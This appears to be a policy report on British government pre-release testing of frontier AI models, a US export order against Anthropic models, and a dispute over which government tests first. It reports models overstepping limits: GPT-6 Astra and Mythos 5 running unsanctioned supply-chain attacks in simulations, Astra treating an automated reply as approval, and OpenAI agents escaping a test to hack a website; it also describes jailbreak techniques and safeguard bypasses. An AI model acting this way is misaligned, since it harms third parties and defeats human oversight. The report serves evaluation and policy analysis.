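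GPT-6 Astra completed this kind of attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

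That reply makes the 29.2% harder to interpret, because a person given the same answer might also think they had some latitude. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The model still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. The institute considers the model's awareness of the simulation a more serious limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid elsewhere, or may behave better because it suspects a test. UK AISI said only that similar behaviour outside a simulation is "possible".

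### What it means to find nothing

UK AISI also helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the testers found no universal bypass. A peer told the Lords in June that the institute had found ways round the model's guardrails before launch. Both accounts can be true, because an attack that extracts one forbidden answer but fails on the next gets round the guardrails without being universal.

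A null result like this depends heavily on how long the testers looked. Suppose that a bypass exists and that a skilled team would need 100 hours on average to find it, with the same chance of success in every hour. A team that stops after 40 hours will miss it about two times in three:

e^(−40/100) ≈ 0.67

The null result would then show that the bypass is probably not easy to find, which is useful because many would-be attackers give up early. But the bypass could still exist, and criminals, who far outnumber testers, can keep looking for months after a launch.

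A null result is also stronger evidence when testers have had the deep access that the institutes had in 2025 than when they have had only a few days with the finished product.

Null results also go out of date. In early trials of Anthropic's filters, attackers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak in the area the filters protected. But government testers found universal jailbreaks against versions of the same kind of filter. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that had passed an earlier test might well have failed one that used this technique.

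### Would somebody else have found it?

| Finding | Would others have missed it? | Did a release or a defence change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults in OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Probably some of them | Yes, OpenAI fixed faults |
| Faults in Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Unclear, because the two institutes share the credit | Yes, Anthropic restructured its safeguards |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April–May 2026 | Partly | Ministers warned businesses |
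| GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, September 2026 | Probably | No public evidence |
| The Astra models' success on Zero Energy, December 2026 | Probably not | The NCSC issued urgent advice |

The clearest case of a finding that others had missed comes from UK AISI's simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was the better behaved of the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, a company that sells protection against such attacks, OpenAI also said in its launch announcement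 that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had.

Both sets of results may be accurate, since a model might respect limits in ordinary coding work and abandon them when it gets stuck on a difficult hacking task. OpenAI warned that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. UK AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for this kind of testing. One of those incidents had happened in its own cyber tests, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. An American tester could have built a similar simulation, but this is the benefit one would hope to get from a second institute, whose team has different experience and tests for something the developer's team had not thought to try.

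The evidence on OpenAI's biological safeguards is also fairly good. OpenAI had commissioned more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns. For ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks, and 16 of these exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat. UK AISI still found new faults, but it had far deeper access than an ordinary attacker, and a skilled private company with the same access might have found them too. The case supports giving somebody deep access more clearly than giving it to a foreign government.

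Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" for most of its examples without saying which were British and which were American. It also pays the public to report faults, and has found that this brings in many reports but that expert teams find subtler attacks. That supports using expert teams, but doesn't show whether CAISI alone would have been enough. CAISI could probably have repeated some of the British work, but with about an eighth of the budget, it would have had to choose which parts.

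It is less clear that the tests of hacking ability found anything new. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity by September. In OpenAI's investigation, the model had built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and had combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* describes the British result as support for OpenAI's rating. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. METR, the American non-profit, had also measured similar progress on software tasks, where its results imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

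Confirmation has some value of its own when the original claim comes from a company that sells the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that UK AISI had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models on equal terms. The results supported only part of the excitement about the model. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of apprentice-level tasks, about the same as its main rivals, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. It stood out on long attacks that required many steps in a row. That finding is more useful to a bank than knowing that a powerful model exists, because it suggests concentrating on stopping intruders who are already inside the network.

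### Did the findings change anything?

None of these cases shows a British finding stopping or delaying a launch. Socket notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra described outside tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. OpenAI still released the model, with its safeguards on. Punto Informatico links the behaviour to OpenAI's later decision to suspend GPT-6.1 Astra, but gives no evidence that the British tests prompted it.

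OpenAI had little time to act on any findings about GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. UK AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month. After UK AISI published its results, OpenAI said it had launched the model with stricter protections against high-risk hacking help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted fuller access, but it did not credit the British tests with either measure.

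The findings had more effect on safeguards. OpenAI's fixes and Anthropic's restructured filters in 2025 are the best evidence that government testing changed a product, and OpenAI explicitly tied improvements to British reports.

The effect on national defences is harder to judge. British ministers used the Mythos Preview findings in a letter warning businesses about AI-assisted attacks, and UK AISI's post pointed organisations to security updates, access controls and the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. In late November ministers had the Zero Energy results before the public did. UK AISI shared them with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before his speech on AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also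 wanted them to take hours instead of days to patch systems that must stay online, and to disconnect old systems they could not patch or monitor.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, admitted that none of this advice was new. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says that the urgency is new. He could have based that argument on OpenAI's own September announcement, but he could also point out that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. He could hardly have said that about a test OpenAI ran under conditions it chose.

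British organisations may not have acted on the earlier letter. In late November, months after the warning about Mythos Preview, an AI-assisted attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and millions of benefit claimants were still locked out of many online services on the fifth day. This single attack doesn't prove that the warning failed, but it does show that the value of an early warning depends on the repairs that follow.

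Early testing at least gives defenders a date to work towards. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027. Once they do, attackers will no longer have to get past a developer's filters or risk losing their accounts.

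### The developer chooses what to test

This record may be selective, because developers decide which models UK AISI gets before launch, when it gets them, and which safeguards are removed. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with the institute but later withheld Mythos 5.1. The government will not say which models the institute has, so outsiders cannot count the ones it never received.

The selection could distort the record in either direction. Published results understate the danger if developers share the models that worry them least, while accounts written mainly about faults already fixed make testing look more effective than it is. The 2025 accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic risk the second distortion because they describe many repairs and hardly mention reports that the companies rejected or left unresolved.

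The choice of checkpoint matters even when a developer cooperates. If Anthropic had supplied only the first version of Mythos Preview, UK AISI would have reported that no model could complete Cooling Tower. A few weeks later, a newer version of the same model could. UK AISI concluded that new versions of an existing model can change its estimate of what the most advanced systems can do. A government that bases its defences on one early test could therefore prepare for the wrong threat.

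UK AISI designs its own tests, so a developer can't steer it towards easy questions, and it can examine public and open-weight models without special permission. It now plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy. It will need each company's agreement to test closed models with the safeguards off.

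## Can US export law stop a developer from giving an ally access?

A developer that wants UK AISI to test its model may need its own government's permission. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign user of two of its models, including allied governments. Several lawyers doubt that export law gives Commerce power over people who only send prompts to a server in the United States. But Anthropic obeyed within hours, so allies lost access despite these doubts. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later.

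### The order of 12 June and its lifting

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Amazon researchers then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which let them look for software flaws and produce exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws).

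*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

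Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on 12 June. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company now needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter, and violating it could lead to criminal charges.

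Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

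On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions could now have Mythos 5. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. All the listed organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A British citizen working for a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a British civil servant could not test it for UK AISI.

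Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Lutnick, quoted in The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. MeriTalk adds that Anthropic promised the US government pre-release access to models and safeguards. The company was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for partners abroad, so the dispute left the US government with earlier access to Anthropic's models while allies waited for one that had already been released.

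In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements and to change the list of approved organisations at any time. He hardly needed to reserve it, because standing regulations give him the power to send such letters, and that power did not lapse when he lifted the order.

### What happened to UK AISI

UK AISI very probably lost access during those 18 days, though this is not publicly confirmed. Lutnick's order covered every foreign person and made no exception for allied governments, and Anthropic said it was removing access "for all users". Chatham House criticised the restrictions on foreign access, which it understood to include non-US safety institutes. It mentioned the EU, which lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, but did not name UK AISI.

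The shutdown did less damage because it came after UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. When a minister told the Lords about the institute's early access to both models on 16 June, four days into the shutdown, she was describing work already done. UK AISI later published a post about Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour in its cyber tests, so it must have had that model at some point, but the post doesn't show that it had access in late June. If the same letter had arrived three weeks earlier, it could have stopped the British safeguard tests altogether.

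### Exports, deemed exports and releases

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product they cover. A company has to establish whether it is exporting something and then whether that export needs a licence. Many exports, such as office chairs shipped to London, don't need one.

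In the ordinary case, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States, which includes transferring a file abroad over the internet.

A company can also export something without it leaving the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat this as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American firm that shows controlled designs to a British engineer in California has, in law, exported them to Britain. If UK AISI sent an Indian citizen who had never become a permanent resident of Britain, the export would be to India. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens and lawful permanent residents, because the regulations treat them as US persons.

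Whether this rule covers AI models depends on what "release" means. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The standard example of a release is handing over source code, the instructions programmers write and can read.

### The letter's two legal grounds

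The letter of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter, by which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. BIS can send one privately and with immediate effect, without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule. Anthropic's letter was broader than any before it, covering all foreigners everywhere.

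One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the regulations (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), which is about military intelligence. Under the text BIS publishes, the bureau may require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence body in certain countries will get the item, or that someone will divert it to a military-intelligence use there. Those countries include Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The section covers the intelligence arms of the armed services, such as Russia's GRU, and a different section covers other government intelligence agencies.

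Neither Britain nor any British organisation is on the list, so a licence requirement for Britain has to rest on the risk of diversion, meaning that a model in British hands might end up with Russian or Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign military-intelligence services, given the models' reported hacking ability. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A ban on all foreigners is also hard to reconcile with a power over "specific exports".

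The other provision was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits the subject better, since a new AI model is plausibly an emerging technology, but the objection is to the procedure. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that a neighbouring paragraph requires before Commerce identifies such a technology. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

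Under both provisions, it is also unclear what Commerce was controlling. The regulations define technology by the product it is needed to develop, produce or use, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any such product. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic might have claimed an exception for software that is already widely available. That exception would fit Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It is debatable even for Fable 5, because Anthropic offered the model widely as a service but kept the weights to itself.

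The choice of section 744.22 also meant that BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. If Anthropic had applied for a licence for UK AISI, officials would have started from the position that they should refuse it. The American organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June did not have to overcome that presumption because Lutnick removed the licence requirement for them, and an ally's best hope was to be added to his list of exempt organisations.

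A developer also can't tell from these grounds which model might be next. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards that Commerce might apply. It could control only models that give an adversary something new, or any model with a sensitive ability, even if rival models have the same one. Anthropic's defence relied on the narrower standard. Hoefer thinks there is also a serious argument for the broader one, because a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. The broader standard would also be easier to administer, and nearly every frontier model would meet it. Under that standard, an ally that planned its testing around American models would have to treat all of them as liable to a sudden order.

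### Is a query an export?

This question matters most to UK AISI because it works mostly through query access. A tester in London who sends a prompt to a server in Virginia does not receive the model's weights or source code.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS considered a similar question and concluded that a customer who uses software on a remote computer has not received an export, as long as the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they are still on the BIS website. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power, although legislators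 sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

Another argument against Commerce rests on how the deemed-export rule treats object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and that people can hardly read. The rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source from it, slowly and with difficulty. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility doesn't make access to object code a release, the possibility of extracting a model's abilities through its answers shouldn't make access to the model a release either.

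Commerce's best reply is that users can distil a model, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. A user who collects enough answers can copy part of the model's ability without having its weights. On this view, each answer gives away a little of the model's technology. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have distilled its models. Distillation may also have worried officials in June. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

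If companies do copy models through queries, distillation is a more serious threat than the comparison with object code suggests. But the threat comes from mass querying followed by training, so it gives Commerce a much stronger reason to restrict users who collect answers on a huge scale than to call every prompt an export.

Rozenshtein considers a different argument for Commerce, based on what the model writes. If Mythos 5 produces a working attack on a piece of software, that text might be controlled technology if someone needs the information to develop or use a product the regulations cover, such as equipment for cyber-attacks. The provider has then clearly released something, because the user can read it. This argument would affect UK AISI more than most customers, since its testers try to get dangerous answers and often have versions without safeguards.

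But this argument fits the June letter badly. Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled products that those answers might help someone build. Harvard Law Review also points out that a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The argument could justify a narrower rule requiring Anthropic to block certain answers to foreign users. It could justify cutting foreigners off completely only if the company's filters didn't work, and Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether they did.

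Commerce's position on queries is therefore weak under the existing regulations. The government might instead have tried sanctions law, which the Treasury administers and which already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", an exemption Congress wrote to protect the free flow of information, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. According to the Harvard Law Review, the sanctions route is even weaker.

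### The rule that would have listed model weights

Weights are much easier to fit into export law, because a company that sends them abroad has clearly transferred something. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10^26 operations (calculations). Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country.

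The rule did not cover open-weight models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule also exempted closed models that needed less training than a model as good as the best open-weight one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved, and the rule would have continued to cover only the small group of models ahead of them.

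BIS treated allies better than other countries, but it wrote that theft or diversion was possible even when the recipient was a vetted organisation in an allied country with strong export controls. It wanted companies to store the weights of the most advanced models abroad only under strict security. Under those conditions, allies had a good chance of getting the weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a presumption of approval for applications from allied countries, including Britain, and a presumption of denial for all others. According to the law-firm note *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a licence exception also let companies send weights to organisations headquartered in those allied countries without applying for a licence.

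Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing it. When Commerce wanted to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a year later, its control list therefore had no working entry for model weights. Even if the rule had still been in force, it would not have stopped UK AISI from sending prompts, because it did not cover using a model on the developer's servers.

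### Five ways to work with an American model

What US law allows British testers to do depends on the form of access and on which view of the law applies. The ordinary reading below follows BIS's earlier practice, and the weights-only control is modelled on the 2025 rule.

| What happens | Ordinary reading | The June letter | A control on weights only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer sends weights to London | An export, but probably no licence needed, since Commerce enforces no listed control on weights | Licence needed | Licence or exception needed, with allies favoured |
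| Staff in London query a model hosted in the United States | Not an export | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| A UK official queries the model in California | Not a release, so not a deemed export | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| The same official handles the weights in California | Probably a deemed export to Britain, but probably no licence needed | Licence needed | Licence or exception probably needed |
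| Testers send their findings home | Usually no licence needed, unless the findings contain controlled technology | Probably not covered | No licence needed |

The official who handles weights in California is a hard case because the answer depends on whether weights count as technology. If they do, showing them to a foreigner is a deemed export. If they are more like object code, since a computer runs them and nobody can read them, the deemed-export rule may not apply. BIS put them in the technology category in 2025 (the "E" in 4E091 stands for technology), and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology. The 2025 rule exempted foreign nationals who were permanent employees of the companies concerned, but a visiting government tester would not have qualified.

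Export law might also restrict the findings that testers send home. The June letter probably did not cover a report that a model completed 22 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, because the report describes the model without giving anyone a copy of it. But if the testers attach a working exploit that the model wrote, the exploit might itself be controlled technology, whatever Commerce has decided about the model. UK AISI could reduce this risk by sending its conclusions home and leaving the most dangerous outputs on an American computer.

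The June letter also removed an incentive to choose the safer form of access. If export controls cover only a model's weights, a developer can avoid applying for a licence by keeping the weights in the United States and letting the ally query the model. But the June letter required the same permission for a single prompt from London as for a full copy of the model.

### The exception for cooperating governments

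The regulations contain an exception that seems to fit allied institutes. Under 15 C.F.R. § 740.11 (eCFR, *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), a company may send many controlled items without a licence to an agency of a "cooperating government" for official use on that government's territory. The cooperating governments are Singapore, Taiwan and those on a list that includes Britain. Civilian agencies qualify, so UK AISI should too.

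The exception excludes several kinds of item, including "cybersecurity items" as another section defines them. If BIS classified a model built to find and exploit software flaws as a cybersecurity item, UK AISI could not use the exception for it. Lutnick's letter did not place the models in any category on the control list, so it is uncertain how BIS would have classified them.

The exception would probably not have helped UK AISI in June anyway, because section 744.22 does not let companies use the part of section 740.11 that covers cooperating governments. It allows only the part that covers items sent by or to a US government agency, and the agency must need the item for its own official use or to carry out a US government programme with a foreign government.

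This leaves a narrow route through CAISI, the American institute. If CAISI received Mythos 5 for a joint test and let British staff use it as part of that test, it could argue that it was carrying out a US government programme with Britain. The programme would have to be "authorized by law" and subject to the president's control in some other way. It is doubtful that the 2024 memorandum between the two institutes, which lists what they intend to do, would be enough. CAISI could not simply pass Anthropic's login details to London, since an agency may not use the exception to act as a go-between for someone outside the US government. The June letter also rested partly on the emerging-technology provision, and it is unclear whether an exception to section 744.22 would overcome a requirement that Commerce based on a different law.

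Another part of section 740.11 would let a developer supply an item directly in support of a cooperative programme with a foreign government. The developer would need a contract with the American agency in charge and written permission from its head. This could work for UK AISI under some future control on models, but not under a letter based on section 744.22. An ally therefore has more ways to keep its access if Commerce issues an ordinary published control than if it sends another letter like June's.

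### The lawsuit and the hearing

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the federal government in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5 to build and run its platform. It asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and also relied on the protection for informational materials in sanctions law.

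Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so Legion was asking the court to cancel an order that no longer had any effect. There is no reported ruling, and a judge might well dismiss the case as moot. Legion's best answer would be that Commerce could impose the controls again, and it could cite Lutnick's letter of 26 June in support. Until a court decides the question, a developer that receives another such letter must either cut off its foreign testers or risk prosecution to establish that it didn't have to, and few companies would take that risk for a British test.

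Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. Democrats asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would not confirm this, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that Commerce had evaluated the risk of the models spreading. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. If the order was based on CAISI's work, UK AISI probably lost its access because of an assessment by its closest partner.

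Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in decisions on ordinary licence applications, but he said that is-informed letters do not require their formal approval. This is a reasonable description of how BIS uses such letters, though it doesn't fully answer the four House members, who had asked about the separate process for emerging technologies. Because that approval isn't required, Commerce can cut off an ally without first consulting the State Department, which would have to deal with the diplomatic consequences.

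Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Another member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary process. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict their models if they stayed out. The White House's September request to OpenAI and Anthropic came about two months after this warning and was not an export order.

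## Should the home government test a model before its allies do?

Under a home-first review, the developer's own government tests a new model before any allied government is allowed to. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to work this way with UK AISI, then reportedly dropped the request within three weeks. This rule is milder than June's export order because the ally still gets the model eventually. But if the home government takes up most of the time between the model's completion and its launch, the ally may get the model too late to change anything.

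### From Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal

The governments and companies involved have put little of this dispute on the record.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| Early September | News breaks that UK AISI did not get the model before launch | Financial Times report, which UK AISI's director later confirmed in a letter |
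| 24 September | Politico reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models from UK AISI until US review | Unnamed sources, including a US official; an unnamed British official then confirmed the report |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request | Newspaper report, with no public confirmation from Washington |
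| 12 October | Narayan says UK AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Minister's speech |
| 10–13 November | UK AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra before launch | UK AISI's own publication |

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company gave UK AISI no explanation, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. It is not clear when the White House asked for US review before UK AISI tests, so the restriction on Mythos 5.1 may have been the first result of that request or a separate decision by Anthropic.

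Two Commons committees were writing letters about AI at the time, at first without mentioning Mythos 5.1. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. She asked how confident he was in developers' own safety tests before launch and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and trade committee, complained to de Zoete that UK AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

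Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, did raise it in the Commons two days later. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all*.

In his reply to Byrne, the main official record of the case, De Zoete acknowledged that UK AISI did not have the model. In the passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he added that UK AISI spoke with Anthropic daily and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) answered a further letter from Byrne, about AI regulation. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not mention access to American models. Politico published its story the next day.

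The story is fairly well supported for one based on unnamed sources, because officials of both governments confirmed it. Its details are less certain. The American official said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model", but UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch three weeks earlier. Both can be true if American testers had already reviewed Astra and the British still had enough time to test it. If the Americans hadn't reviewed it first, the policy was newer than the official claimed.

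It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly connected it to three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly also counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. By the time Politico published its story, UK AISI could have used those models like any other customer, with the safeguards on, but it would have missed the chance to test them before launch or with the safeguards off.

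*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, relayed a Telegraph report that developers could again give UK AISI early access without running into trouble with the Trump administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. The next day at Imperial College London, Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government had worked for weeks "to retain access" to models before release, including at a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House. "Retain" implies that Britain had never quite lost access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

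The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence that the White House had changed its mind about OpenAI and Anthropic, because the reported request went to those two companies and Google had promised UK AISI priority access the previous December. The mention is still of some interest because Google had said it would limit the model to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

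Better evidence came in November, when OpenAI gave UK AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. There is no comparable public evidence for Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Washington dropped the idea of testing first or only agreed to finish its tests sooner. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

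### Why Washington wants to go first

The American official gave Politico two reasons, that the companies are American and that US systems should be secure before partners get the models. The first reason matters because only the US government can order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop serving a model worldwide, as Commerce in effect did in June, and voters would probably blame it first if it let a disastrous launch go ahead. UK AISI can only report what it finds, so it makes some sense for the US government to test first. But this is a better argument for telling the US government quickly than for making UK AISI wait, because a developer could pass on a British finding the day it received it.

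The argument about securing US systems depends on the time between finding a flaw and repairing it. Suppose testers discover that a new model can break into control software that American water companies use. Until the companies repair it, anyone who knows about the flaw could leak it. An ally's intelligence agency might also want to keep the flaw secret and use it against a third country, as British and American agencies sometimes do. If the US government tests alone, it can learn which systems the model can break into, warn their owners and check the repairs before anyone abroad knows about the flaws.

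A supporter could add that a model is easier to secure when only one government has it, because the developer has fewer accounts to protect and fewer people to investigate after a leak. Security matters at this stage because testers often use versions with the safeguards off, when even the developer is unsure what the model can do.

It isn't obvious that only a few American agencies would get the model, though. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration which agencies evaluated models and decided on foreign access. It lists seven bodies that might have a role, including the National Security Agency and the National Security Council, but not the Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic a month later. If that many bodies get the model, adding one British institute is a much smaller proportional increase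 than going from one tester to two.

Other arguments are less about testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To Washington, a British-led group of institutes that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. According to The Next Web, he concluded that a British AI strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two more years "is unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer who takes the American side, suggested that Britain would get models sooner if it regulated online speech less.

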